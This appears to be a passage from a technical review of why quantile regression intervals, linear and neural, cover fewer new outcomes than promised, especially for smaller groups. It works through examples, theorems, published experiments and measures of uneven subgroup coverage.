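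Chen and Li (2026), in *Colorful Pinball*, point out the mismatch. If the aim is a small average squared coverage error, each squared quantile error should count in proportion to f², but the pinball loss counts it in proportion to f. The loss therefore gives too little weight to cases with a high density, where a small quantile error causes a large coverage error. When outcomes differ only in centre and scale, the density is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so the underweighted cases are the quiet ones. (Their remedy is to multiply the loss by an estimate of the density during training.)

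This mismatch favours a noisier minority. Per case, the loss penalises a given coverage error three times as heavily in a group with three times the standard deviation, so training a model with limited flexibility puts more weight on correcting the noisy group's coverage than the quiet group's. *Interpretation and Semiparametric Efficiency in Quantile Regression under Misspecification* (Lee, 2015) shows that a misspecified quantile regression minimises a weighted coverage error, and the expansion implies that the weights are larger where outcomes are more dispersed. So for small errors the mismatch can't explain why a noisier minority has lower coverage. It would better explain undercoverage in a quiet group.

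For large errors, the density at the true quantile is a poor guide to how much weight the loss gives a case. Angrist and colleagues derive the exact weight. They show that a misspecified linear fit minimises a weighted average of squared quantile errors. In one form of their result, the weight is half the average density between the fitted and the true quantile, multiplied by how common the case is. In the shared-interval example, the average density between the fitted end at 2.37 and each group's true quantile is 0.057 for the majority and 0.064 for the minority, so the two groups count about equally per case. Multiplying by the shares of 80% and 20% gives the majority about 3.5 times the minority's weight, and averaging the true quantiles of 1.64 and 4.93 with those weights gives 2.37. The shared interval is close to the majority's because there are four times as many majority cases, and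 the loss barely discounts the minority for being noisy.

Chen and Li's comparison also reverses in this example. The shared upper end that minimises the average squared coverage error is about 4.93, the minority's own quantile. There, almost 100% of the majority falls below the fit instead of 95%, an error of only 5 points, whereas at the majority's quantile the minority would be 24 points short. So a coverage criterion can give a noisy minority better coverage than the pinball loss does when the errors are large.

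The errors in the two-group simulation were too large for the expansion to be accurate. With the pinball loss and λ = 3, a centred minority interval of the fitted width would end about 1.8 units inside the true quantile on each side. The expansion predicts that this would reduce coverage by 6 percentage points at each end, but the reduction calculated from the normal distribution is 9.

But the simulation's other results don't match what a model that compromises between the groups would do with unlimited data. Such a model would overcover the majority and still cover 90% of all cases, provided it has a free constant for each end of the interval. The simulated networks undercovered both groups. Their coverage was also higher on the training data than on the test data, and with unlimited data the two would be equal for any model, however rigid.

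## Why limited data lowers coverage, and lowers it more for the smaller group

A model trained on a few thousand examples gives a quantile that is too high for some cases and too low for others. These errors lower average coverage, because the cases where the quantile is too low lose more coverage than the others gain.

### Why the errors do not cancel

Suppose an outcome is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its 95% quantile is 1.645, and the fitted quantile is 0.5 too high for half of the cases and 0.5 too low for the other half. Then 98.4% of outcomes fall below the fitted quantile in the first half and 87.4% in the second. The average is 92.9% instead of 95%, even though the errors average zero. The 7.6 points lost where the quantile is too low exceed the 3.4 gained where it is too high, because more outcomes lie just below 1.645 than just above it.

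Smaller errors do much less damage. With errors of 0.25 in each direction, the two coverages are 97.1% and 91.8%, and their average is 94.5%. Halving the error has reduced the loss from 2.1 points to 0.5, about a quarter. For small errors that average zero,

Average coverage lost at one end ≈ |f′| × s² / 2

where f′ is the slope of the outcome's density at the true quantile and s is the typical size of the error (its root mean square). For a standard normal outcome, f′ is about −0.17 at the 95% quantile. The larger effect, density times error, has the same size in both directions and averages out.

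Errors in a fitted quantile usually shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so a group with a quarter of the data has about twice the error and four times the loss. This applies to the minority in the two-group simulation, which has about 1,000 training cases, compared with about 4,000 for the majority.

A 90% interval loses coverage at both ends, and the losses add up. Suppose the outcome is normally distributed. If every interval has the right width but sits 0.5 standard deviations too high or too low, it covers 85.8% instead of 90%. If half the intervals are 0.5 standard deviations too short at each end and half are too long by the same amount, the short ones cover 74.8% and the long ones 96.8%, which also averages 85.8%.

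The argument depends on the density falling as one moves outwards past the quantile, as it does for any bell-shaped distribution. It also takes the size of the errors as given and depends on their averaging zero. A theory of quantile regression has to derive both the size and the average of the errors from the way the model was trained.

### How much coverage a linear model loses

Bai and colleagues did this for linear models. When a linear model with d features learns the τ-quantile from n examples, and τ is above one half, the share of new outcomes below the fit is about

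τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/n

A fitted 90% quantile covers about 86% of new outcomes with ten examples per feature, and a fitted 95% quantile covers about 92.75% with twenty. For a given number of examples per feature, the loss in coverage is larger for more extreme quantiles and zero for the median. By symmetry, an interval loses as much coverage at its lower end as at its upper end.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

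- The outcome is a linear function of the features plus noise, so the model has the right form.
- The features are Gaussian.
- The noise has the same smooth distribution for every case, whatever its features.
- Training reaches the exact minimum of the pinball loss, with no penalty on the coefficients.
- The numbers of features and examples both grow, with d/n settling at a small constant.

The last assumption separates the result from classical theory, in which d stays fixed while n grows. Classical theory implies that coverage errors shrink like 1/√n, but it doesn't imply that they tend to be negative.

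Bai and colleagues prove the theorem in three steps. They begin by writing coverage as a function of two errors, one in the intercept and one in the coefficients. With Gaussian features, the coefficient error makes the fitted quantile too high or too low by a normally distributed amount, whose standard deviation is the length of the coefficient error vector. They then show that, as n and d grow, both errors converge to fixed values, which solve a system of three equations. Finally, they expand those values for small d/n. The squared coefficient error is approximately

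τ(1 − τ)/f² × d/n

where f is the density of the noise at its τ-quantile. For normal noise and the 95% quantile, this gives a typical error of 0.47 noise standard deviations with twenty examples per feature and 0.24 with eighty. These are close to the errors of 0.5 and 0.25 in the example above, and they correspond to 50 features with 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

The effect of the coefficient error on coverage depends on the shape of the noise, and so does the effect of the intercept error. Their sum doesn't. The table gives the change in coverage, in percentage points, for a 95% quantile with twenty examples per feature, calculated from the formulas in the proof:

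| Density near the 95% quantile | Coefficient error | Intercept error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.00 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| Normal | −1.89 | −0.36 | −2.25 |
| Exponential tail | −2.38 | +0.13 | −2.25 |

The coefficient column shows the curvature effect, which is zero for a flat density and largest where the density falls steeply. The intercept partly compensates for this effect. Coefficient errors scatter the outcomes more widely around the fit, so training raises the intercept to keep 95% of the training outcomes below the fit. The intercept still ends up too low because training sets it with the same examples that determined the coefficients, and those examples lie closer to the fit than new ones do. Setting the intercept on independent data would make the compensation complete.

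Bai and colleagues call the coefficient error the main source of undercoverage because it never raises coverage, while the intercept error can. A second theorem supports this for a wider range of data. It requires the features to be symmetrically distributed with thin tails, and it lets the spread of the noise vary with the features, as long as the spread is the same at opposite feature values. For quantiles above 75%, any sufficiently accurate estimate of the coefficients then lowers coverage by at least an amount proportional to its squared error, whatever method produced it. But the theorem assumes that the intercept is known, so it doesn't account for intercept error that could offset this loss.

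Simulations tested the main result using 100 features, normal noise, between 200 and 5,000 examples, and quantile levels from 0.5 to 0.98. The fitted quantiles consistently covered less often than promised, and the shortfall was larger at higher levels. Coverage closely matched the full equations at every ratio of features to examples. The short formula was accurate at almost every ratio for the 80% quantile, but only at small ratios for the 90% and 95% quantiles.

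Coverage fell less on real data than the formula predicts. Linear 90% quantiles fitted to a survey of medical expenditure covered 89.8% of outcomes with a hundred examples per feature and 87.2% with five, where the formula gives 82%. Coverage was still 87.0% when the real outcomes were replaced with artificial ones from a linear model, so a wrongly specified model does not explain the gap between 87% and 82%. The gap may come from the survey's features, which are not Gaussian, or from training that stopped short of the exact minimum.

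### Counting the cases that lie on the fit

In the 2025 simulation by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, which used 300 examples and a 10% target, the miss rate was on target with one feature, visibly too high with 15 and 30, and more than double the target with 90. The short formula gives 12%, 14% and 22% for 15, 30 and 90 features, so it works reasonably well here even at about three examples per feature.

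Gibbs and colleagues rely mainly on a fast way to calculate leave-one-out coverage, the share of training cases that would each be covered by a model trained without that case. Calculating it directly takes one fit per case. They get it from a single fit, using the weight that quantile regression implicitly gives each training case. The weight is −(1 − τ) if the outcome is below the fit, τ if it is above, and somewhere between the two if it lies exactly on the fit. They prove that a case with a negative weight would be covered if left out, and a case with a positive weight would be missed.

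These weights also give a simple explanation of the formula. Consider a 95% quantile with 50 features and 1,000 examples. A linear fit passes exactly through about as many outcomes as it has coefficients, here about 50. If the model has an intercept, the weights of all the cases add up to zero. When d/n is small, the equations of Bai and colleagues imply that the weights of the 50 cases on the fit are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.95, with an average of 0.45. The weights then add up to zero with 925 outcomes below the fit and 25 above:

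925 × (−0.05) + 25 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.45 = 0

Training coverage is 97.5% if the 50 cases on the fit count as covered. But if the model hadn't trained on them, only the 5% with negative weights, two or three cases, would be covered, and the others would lie above the fit. Leave-one-out coverage is therefore (925 + 2.5)/1,000, or 92.75%, which matches the formula. The shape of the noise doesn't affect this result, because its density is nearly constant in a narrow band around the fit.

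### Correcting the average

Training at a higher level can offset a known loss of coverage. Solving the formula for that level gives (τ − d/2n)/(1 − d/n), so with twenty examples per feature, one would train at 97.4% to get 95% coverage. Duchi tested this correction in a calibration model with one constant for each of many overlapping groups. Without a correction, coverage was too low, especially with fewer than about ten cases per constant. The formula's correction worked better than multiplying the target by 1 + d/n, which was a little too cautious.

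Gibbs and colleagues propose three corrections that don't rely on the formula:

- Level adjustment trains at whichever level makes leave-one-out coverage equal to the target.
- Additive adjustment replaces the free intercept with a fixed constant, and chooses the constant in the same way.
- Dual thresholding adds the new case to the training data with a guessed outcome, and includes in the interval the guesses whose weight is below a threshold taken from the training weights.

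With few examples per feature, adjusting only the level or the constant may not be enough. In the simulations of a 90% quantile, the level adjustment restored coverage with at least ten examples per feature, but with fewer, even a level close to 100% could leave coverage too low. The additive adjustment hit its upper limit at about three examples per feature and still undercovered. Adding a penalty on large coefficients made both adjustments work at every ratio tested. A penalty alone, at the original level, could also restore coverage, but it had to be stronger and made the coefficients less accurate.

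Dual thresholding builds on an earlier method by the same researchers that compares the weight with a random number. The earlier method has exactly the right coverage on average, but its result depends heavily on the random number drawn. With five examples per feature, the average fitted quantile varied by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw. Dual thresholding removes this variation by using a fixed threshold, but it still needs extra computation for each new case.

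The three corrections were tested on 90% intervals for two real datasets, predicting violent crime rates using data from 400 communities and how often a news article was shared using data from 200 articles. Plain quantile regression undercovered more as the number of features grew. All three corrections had the right average coverage, as did conformal calibration. Level and additive adjustment produced the shortest intervals, while the random method's intervals were up to twice as long as those from level adjustment.

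The methods differed more on multiaccuracy error, which measures whether misses are related to a feature. For a feature that is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, it equals the group's coverage error. Dual thresholding had the smallest errors. The level and additive adjustments did worse because their penalty biases the coefficients, as weight decay does in the earlier example with unlimited data, but both did much better than plain quantile regression and conformal calibration. Conformal calibration moves both ends of every interval by the same amount, so it corrected the average but left larger errors that depended on the features. The researchers report the largest error over all features instead of coverage for particular groups, so their results don't show how a minority would fare.

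The leave-one-out shortcut requires a linear model with a convex penalty, so it doesn't apply to a whole neural network.

### What this implies for two unequal groups

The formula describes one population, but we can extrapolate it to the two-group simulation by imagining a separate linear model for each group. No one has proved that it holds for those data. With 50 features, each end of the interval loses 0.45 × 50/n of coverage, so the two ends together lose 0.9 × 50/n.

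| Group | Training examples | Examples per feature | Predicted loss for a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4,000 | 80 | 1.1 points |
| Minority | 1,000 | 20 | 4.5 points |

Solving the full equations for normal noise raises the estimate of the minority's coverage loss to about 5 points. The minority loses about four times as much coverage as the majority because it has a quarter as many examples, and the size of its noise makes no difference.

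The predicted direction matches the simulation, where coverage with the pinball loss and lower minority noise was 10 points too low for the majority and 24 points too low for the minority. But the predicted shortfalls are far too small, and the predicted ratio between the groups is four, while the simulated ratio is a little over two. One reason is that the network isn't linear. It has roughly 7,500 weights, so 50 is probably much too low a measure of its capacity to fit noise.

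The number of examples in a group affects coverage only relative to how much the model estimates from them. If the model estimated only two numbers for the minority, the 50th and the 950th of its 1,000 outcomes in order of size, the interval between them would cover on average 900/1,001 of new cases, or 89.9%, which is about 0.09 percentage points short of 90%. Estimating 50 coefficients at each end makes the shortfall about 50 times as large.

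The loss also depends on whether the groups share coefficients. Suppose a correctly specified linear model has the same 50 coefficients for both groups and a separate intercept for each. A rough extension of the count of cases on the fit suggests that if the groups' outcomes are equally dispersed, both lose about 0.9 points of coverage, despite their unequal sizes. If the minority's outcomes are seven times as dispersed, the majority loses about 1.1 points and the minority only about 0.2, because an error in the shared coefficients is small compared with the minority's spread. This suggests that imbalance lowers the minority's coverage through random error only to the extent that the model learns something separate for the minority. The model in the simulation had to do so because the minority needed much wider intervals.

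No published theorem seems to give the exact coverage of two unequal groups in a single fitted quantile model. The existing results for groups limit the size of the error without giving its sign. Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, study calibration by a single quantile regression with one constant per group. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage error of a group with population share π is at most

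(1/π) × [C√(k/n) + k/n + m√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)]

where k is the number of groups, m is the larger of τ and 1 − τ, and C is an unspecified constant. For a 95% quantile, 5,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the last term alone allows an error of 20 points for a 20% minority and 5 points for the majority. The bound is correct but much too loose to predict the actual loss, which is a fraction of a point for a model this simple.

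Exact results for two groups exist for ordinary prediction error. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) analyses ridge regression, which minimises squared error with a penalty on large coefficients, including the case of a separate model for each group. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) derives the minority's prediction error from the number of parameters per example, the majority's share and the angle between the two groups' true coefficients. In that theory, adding parameters beyond the number of examples lowers the minority's prediction error or leaves it unchanged. This result may not carry over to coverage, because a model can predict the centre of the outcomes more accurately and still give intervals that are too narrow.

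## Network size and training length

For the two-group simulation, the linear theory predicts that coverage falls by about 1 point for the majority and 5 for the minority. With the networks, it fell by 10 points for the majority and 24 for the minority. Two differences from linear models might explain the larger drops. Networks have many more weights than there are features, so they can fit more of the noise, and they are trained in thousands of small steps, so the result depends on when training stops.

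### Wider networks cover less

Bai and colleagues compared four models on six real datasets covering crime rates in US communities, bike rentals, the results of Tennessee schoolchildren and three rounds of a medical expenditure survey (MEPS). Each model estimated a one-sided 90% quantile and trained for 1,500 epochs. One model was linear. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 64 units per layer and the other with 512. The fourth was a 512-unit network with every layer frozen except the last. The table gives average test coverage over eight runs.

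| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Linear | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 512, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 1,599 | 100 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| Star (schools) | 1,728 | 39 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Bike | 8,708 | 18 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| MEPS 19 | 12,628 | 139 | 90.1% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| MEPS 20 | 14,032 | 139 | 90.1% | 86.5% | 80.8% | 89.6% |
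| MEPS 21 | 12,524 | 139 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |

On every dataset, the wider network's intervals covered a smaller share of new outcomes than the narrower network's. On the Community data, where the wider network has about 315,000 weights and only 1,599 training examples, its intervals missed 37% of new outcomes instead of 10%.

But the number of weights is a poor predictor of the loss of coverage. On the Bike data, the wide network has about 31 weights per example and falls only 2.3 points short of the promised coverage. MEPS 19 and MEPS 21 have the same number of features and almost the same number of examples, yet the wide network's coverage differs by more than 5 points between them.

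Training the earlier layers seems to cause the loss of coverage. The frozen network covered 87.9%, and coverage fell by 25 points when the earlier layers were trained too. The d/n formula would put the frozen network's coverage at only about 77%, because its last layer is a linear model on 512 units fitted to 1,599 examples. The 512 fixed units probably overlap so much that they act like far fewer separate features, and 1,500 epochs may be too few to use all of them.

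These figures are averages over all test cases. Bai and colleagues didn't report coverage by group, so the experiment shows that large networks undercover but not that they undercover minority groups more than others. It also doesn't separate the effect of network size from that of training length. Every network trained for the same number of epochs, the paper describes no early stopping, and a wider network may overfit sooner.

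### What happens if training never stops

Suppose a model is flexible enough to change its fit for one training case without affecting the others. The case's outcome is 3, both ends of its interval start at 0, and each training step moves an end by 0.01 times the slope of the pinball loss. The slope is 0.95 for the upper end and 0.05 for the lower end while each is below the outcome. The upper end therefore reaches 3 after about 316 steps, when the lower end is still at 0.16. From then on the training outcome counts as covered, but the interval keeps shrinking until the lower end also reaches 3 after 6,000 steps and the interval has no width.

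Bai and colleagues prove that a linear model ends up in this state when it has sufficiently more features than training examples. Their proof assumes Gaussian features and noise that is symmetric around zero with thin tails. Training starts with all coefficients at zero, and every step adds some combination of the training examples' feature vectors. Only one set of coefficients reachable this way fits every training outcome exactly, and gradient descent converges to it at any quantile level τ, though the steps differ.

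The final fit passes through training outcomes whose noise is as often positive as negative. Its predictions for new cases are therefore about as likely to be too high as too low, and one-sided coverage approaches 50% whether τ is 0.8 or 0.95. The fits for τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95 are then identical, so the interval between them has zero width and covers almost no outcomes.

The same symmetry would give each group 50% one-sided coverage, whatever its share of the data. At the end of training, the groups would have no coverage gap because both would have useless intervals. A gap can arise earlier in training if one group's intervals shrink sooner than the other's.

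On the Community data, the 512-unit network's one-sided coverage still rose with the target level, reaching 56%, 63% and 74% for targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. If the lower end of an interval missed as often as the upper end did at the 95% target, a nominal 90% interval would contain about 49% of new outcomes.

A similar collapse occurs in mean-variance networks, which output a mean and a variance instead of two quantiles. Once the mean fits every training outcome, a smaller variance always lowers the loss, and the pull towards zero gets stronger as the variance shrinks. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) found that without held-out data the predicted variances shrank to almost zero, and the uncertainty estimates were extremely poor on new cases as a result. Many of the same networks did well after recalibration on held-out data. The pinball loss is less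 prone to runaway collapse, because it cannot fall below zero and its slope never exceeds 0.95 at either end of a 90% interval. This may be why the quantile networks' intervals still had some width after 1,500 epochs.

### How much the majority counts

A common explanation for poor minority coverage is that the majority dominates training. In the two-group simulation, the majority dominates by one measure but not by another.

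The majority makes up 80% of the cases, and it also supplies about 80% of the gradient. The slope of the pinball loss doesn't depend on how far an outcome is from the fit. For a 90% interval, a covered case has a slope of 0.05 at each end, or 0.10 in total, and a missed case has 0.95 at one end and 0.05 at the other, or 1.00 in total. If both groups have the same miss rate, their shares of the gradient equal their shares of the cases. If the miss rates on the training data were as far apart as they were on the test data (20% and 34%), the minority's share would rise from 20% to about 26%. (These are slopes with respect to the network's output. The step for each weight also depends on how strongly the output responds to that weight.)

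The loss itself grows with distance. For normally distributed outcomes with standard deviation σ, the expected pinball loss at the true 95% quantile is 0.103 × σ, and it is the same at the 5% quantile. If the minority's standard deviation is s times the majority's, then

Minority's share of the loss = 0.2s / (0.2s + 0.8)

| Minority's dispersion relative to the majority's | Minority's share of the loss |
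|---|---|
| Half | 11% |
| Equal | 20% |
| 4 times | 50% |
| 6.7 times (λ = 3) | 63% |
| 22 times (λ = 10) | 85% |

In both versions of the simulation, the minority accounts for most of the loss. The shares are similar for the excess loss, which is the part that training can still remove. This part is also proportional to σ if both groups' fits are wrong by the same fraction of their own standard deviation.

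### Stopping on the combined validation loss

Feldman and colleagues used the combined validation loss of both groups to decide when to stop training, and the minority accounts for 63% or 85% of that loss. The choice of epoch therefore depends mainly on the minority, which makes up only about 110 of the 560 validation cases. By the same arithmetic, those cases cause more than 90% of the random variation in the average loss.

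This makes it unlikely that the majority determined when training stopped. If anything, stopping on pooled data should harm the majority at λ = 10, where it contributes only 15% of the validation loss. Yet its coverage was slightly higher there than at λ = 3, although its intervals were also 18% wider. Stopping on pooled data is more likely to harm a minority whose outcomes are no more dispersed than the majority's, since such a group contributes at most 20% of the loss.

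No one seems to have tested this in a quantile network. In the simulation, the minority's coverage was higher on the training data than on the test data, which suggests overfitting more than stopping training too soon. If the network had not yet learned the minority, its coverage would have been low on both.

### The order in which a network learns

Experiments on classification suggest that networks learn small groups later than large ones. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. The network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. When they gave the rare digits more weight in the loss, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model of the network, the delay grows with the square root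 of the imbalance, so a tenfold imbalance makes learning about three times slower for the rare classes.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports the same delay on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One network needed 291% more training for the minority to catch up at the most severe imbalance (1%) and 114% more at the mildest (30%). Greater capacity reduced the delay but didn't remove it.

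In very large networks, reweighting examples affects the fit during training but not at the end. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, for squared error, linear models with more features than examples and extremely wide networks end at essentially the same fit with or without reweighting. A penalty on the model's parameters changes this only if it is strong enough to make the training fit clearly worse. Zhao and Thrampoulidis likewise found no difference at the end of training in their simplified model.

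Bai and colleagues' argument extends this result to the pinball loss in a linear model. Multiplying a group's loss by a positive number changes the size of its steps, but training can still reach only one fit that passes through every outcome. Reweighting would therefore not keep the intervals from collapsing if training ran to the end. The classification results don't settle whether it helps a quantile network that stops earlier, because a classifier that stops early may have learned too little about the minority, while the quantile networks in the simulation had already fitted some of the minority's noise.

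### Memorising the minority

A network memorises an example when it fits that example's outcome without learning anything that helps with similar cases. In classification, networks seem especially prone to memorising examples from small groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes high training accuracy and poor test accuracy on minority examples to a small portion of the network's neurons. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that switching off the neurons that memorise individual minority examples improved test accuracy for the worst-performing group in about 75% of cases.

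When a quantile regression network memorises, the ends of its intervals move towards individual training outcomes, as in the example with an outcome of 3. A minority with 1,000 examples has fewer neighbouring cases to hold the ends apart than a majority with 4,000, so its intervals could shrink sooner. Memorisation is the best-tested of the proposed mechanisms for quantile networks, because it would explain both the overfitting in the simulation and the effect of network width. But nobody seems to have measured group coverage at several network sizes, and the recent experiments on memorising small groups concern categories, not numerical outcomes.

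### Shared weights and penalties

Both groups in the simulation use the same hidden layers. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* examines how sharing a model affects ordinary prediction error by comparing the difference in test error between two groups when each has its own model with the difference when they share one. Sharing can enlarge the difference even if the groups are equally large. In some cases the best penalty or training time avoids this, and some differences remain however many parameters the model has. The theory covers a simplified network with a random, linear hidden layer, trained with squared error, so it shows that sharing can do harm but gives little indication of how much coverage a minority would lose. Training a separate quantile network for each group in the simulation would test this directly, but Feldman and colleagues report only shared networks.

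A strong penalty on the weights can lower the minority's coverage, as in the weight decay example, but a weak one lets the network fit noise. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) shows both failures in networks that predict a mean and a variance. With little regularisation, the predicted mean passed through nearly every training outcome or the predicted variance followed individual errors. With a very strong penalty on the variance, the network predicted the same noise level for every input. The change between these extremes was often abrupt, the range of penalties that worked well was fairly narrow, and results varied considerably between repeated runs.

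A single noise level for everyone would act much like the shared interval in the large-sample example, which overcovered the majority. The simulated networks undercovered both groups, so too strong a penalty is not the main problem there. Feldman and colleagues used two other restraints on their nine real datasets, early stopping and dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, but average coverage still fell short. How a weight penalty changes the gap between groups in a quantile network remains untested.

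## Coverage by subgroup on real data, and how it is measured

On real data, average coverage is easy to check, and it is usually too low for networks without later correction. Feldman and colleagues trained their plain pinball network on nine datasets: comment counts for Facebook posts (two versions) and blog posts, a property of proteins (bio), the movement of a robot arm (kin8nm), the condition of a ship's propulsion plant (naval) and three rounds of the MEPS medical expenditure survey. Each network had three hidden layers of 64 units. The data were split into 54% for training, 6% for early stopping and 40% for testing. The table gives average test coverage over 30 random splits, where the nominal level is 90%.

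| Dataset | Training examples | Weights per example | Pinball loss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook 1 | 22,100 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 89.0% |
| Facebook 2 | 43,900 | 0.3 | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Blog | 28,300 | 0.9 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Bio | 24,700 | 0.4 | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Kin8nm | 4,400 | 2.0 | 84.6% | 90.5% |
| Naval | 6,400 | 1.5 | 89.9% | 92.0% |
| MEPS 19 | 8,500 | 2.0 | 82.4% | 83.7% |
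| MEPS 20 | 9,500 | 1.8 | 82.8% | 84.9% |
| MEPS 21 | 8,500 | 2.1 | 82.5% | 85.3% |

With the pinball loss, coverage was below 90% on every dataset, by 4.5 points on average. The formula for linear models predicts a shortfall of about 1.5 points on MEPS 19 and 0.2 on kin8nm, but the networks fell short by 7.6 and 5.4. As in the experiments on network width, the number of weights explains only part of the pattern. Coverage was poor on the four datasets with about two weights per example, but it was just as poor on the blog data, which had half as many weights per example, and it was almost exactly 90% on the naval data.

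### Looking for an undercovered group that nobody has named

On these datasets, Feldman and colleagues used several measures of uneven coverage that don't require a list of groups. They didn't report coverage for named groups, such as older patients in the medical survey.

For one of them, they trained a second network with the extra penalty they propose, and picked the tenth of test cases whose intervals it widened the most. The plain network's coverage of those cases differed from its average by 8.5 to 16.8 points. These are absolute differences, which don't show the direction, but on kin8nm the plain network must have undercovered those cases. Its average there was 84.6%, and adding 16.8 points would give more than 100%, so it probably covered about 68% of them.

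They then fitted a decision tree to find a group that contained many of these cases and could be described by a few features, such as "over 60 with a chronic illness". The group had to contain at least 5% of the test cases. Neither step uses the test outcomes, so the search isn't biased towards groups in which many outcomes fell outside the interval by chance.

A third measure, worst-slab coverage, comes from work on classification by Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi. A slab is the set of cases for which a weighted sum of the features lies between two limits. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage found in a search over many random sets of weights and many limits, excluding slabs with too few cases (often fewer than a tenth of the total). Feldman and colleagues report the gap between worst-slab and average coverage. The table gives all three gaps for the plain pinball network, in percentage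 points, and a correlation that the next paragraphs explain.

| Dataset | Most-widened tenth | Decision-tree group | Worst slab | Correlation of width and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook 1 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 0.06 |
| Facebook 2 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 0.10 |
| Blog | 12.8 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 0.04 |
| Bio | 8.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| Kin8nm | 16.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| Naval | 8.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.27 |
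| MEPS 19 | 13.0 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 0.06 |
| MEPS 20 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 0.05 |
| MEPS 21 | 12.9 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 0.06 |

The evidence of an undercovered group is clearest on the medical and blog data. On MEPS 19, a group with 5% of the test cases has about 316 people. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.7 points in a group that size, while the gap in the tree group was 7.2 points. On bio and kin8nm, the gaps for the tree group and the worst slab are small enough that chance could explain most of them.

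Worst-slab coverage can miss a group whose coverage is far below average. In the two-group simulation at λ = 3, the minority's coverage was 10.7 points below the average, but the worst-slab gap was only 2.2 points. With 50 features, a random set of weights typically gives the group label a weight of about 0.14, so a slab rarely separates the groups. In the tenth of cases furthest along a typical direction, the minority's share is about 31% instead of 20%, which lowers coverage by 1.5 points. Even if a slab of 200 cases had the same true coverage as the whole population, chance alone would produce a gap of about 2.4 points on average.

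### The relation between width and coverage

If intervals have the right coverage at every value of the features, their widths don't help predict which ones will contain the outcome. Feldman and colleagues prove this and use it as a check. They compute the absolute value of the correlation between an interval's width and a variable that is 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal value is zero.

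Its size depends on the size of the undercovered group. If each group's intervals have a constant width, the correlation is

√(π(1 − π)) × (coverage gap) / √(c(1 − c))

where π is the minority's share and c is average coverage. A 20% minority with coverage 13.3 points below the majority's gives 0.4 × 0.133 / 0.42, or 0.13. The networks in the simulation had 0.105. For a 2% minority with the same gap, the correlation would be about 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a test set of 1,400 cases, where the standard error is about 0.03.

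The correlation and the worst-slab gap order the real datasets in roughly opposite ways, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between the two columns. Kin8nm and naval have the highest correlations and some of the smallest slab gaps, while the blog data have the lowest correlation and the largest slab gap. The two measures detect different kinds of unevenness, so a low value of one does not guarantee a low value of the other.

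A correlation only captures a trend in one direction, so if a network undercovers both its narrowest and its widest intervals, the two effects can cancel. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based measure of dependence, avoids this problem. It measures whether pairs of cases with similar interval widths have the same result, covered or missed, more often than chance would produce. With unlimited data, it is zero only if width and coverage are independent. Its values range from about 0.0001 to 0.002 on the nine datasets, but they can't be translated into points of coverage, so HSIC is useful mainly for comparing two methods on the same data.

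Coverage can be wrong even when it is independent of interval width. A network that covers 70% of every group has a correlation and an HSIC of zero. The single fixed interval in the earlier example also scores zero on both because its width is the same for everyone, yet it covers only 57% of the minority. More generally, neither measure can detect an undercovered group whose intervals are as wide as everyone else's.

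### Testing random subgroups

Chung and colleagues use a stricter standard, adversarial group calibration, which requires correct coverage in every subset of the population with non-zero probability. A finite test set can't verify this, so they draw random subgroups of a given size from the test data and report the error of the worst one. They measure error as the distance between the quantile level and the share of outcomes below the fitted quantile, averaged over all levels.

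On eight standard datasets, a network trained with the pinball loss had average errors of 2.6 to 9.8 points over the whole test set. Its predictions tended to be the narrowest of the five methods compared, but they were often less well calibrated. A method that estimates quantiles from neighbouring cases had the lowest error in the worst random subgroup on six of the eight datasets.

Random subgroups are a poor way to find a minority, because they resemble the whole test set. In the simulation, a random tenth of the test set has 140 cases, of which about 28 belong to the minority. Even a subgroup with 42, which would be very unusual, would have expected coverage only 1.3 points below the average. The worst coverage among many random subgroups therefore reflects the average error and chance more than the coverage of any real group.

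### Groups that researchers chose in advance

Most of the methods in studies that report coverage for specific groups on real data didn't use the pinball loss. *PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with three conformal methods on 17 datasets, at a nominal level of 90%. All the models predicted a single value, which was turned into an interval by calibrating on data outside the model's training sample. Average coverage was between 89% and 92% for every method on every dataset.

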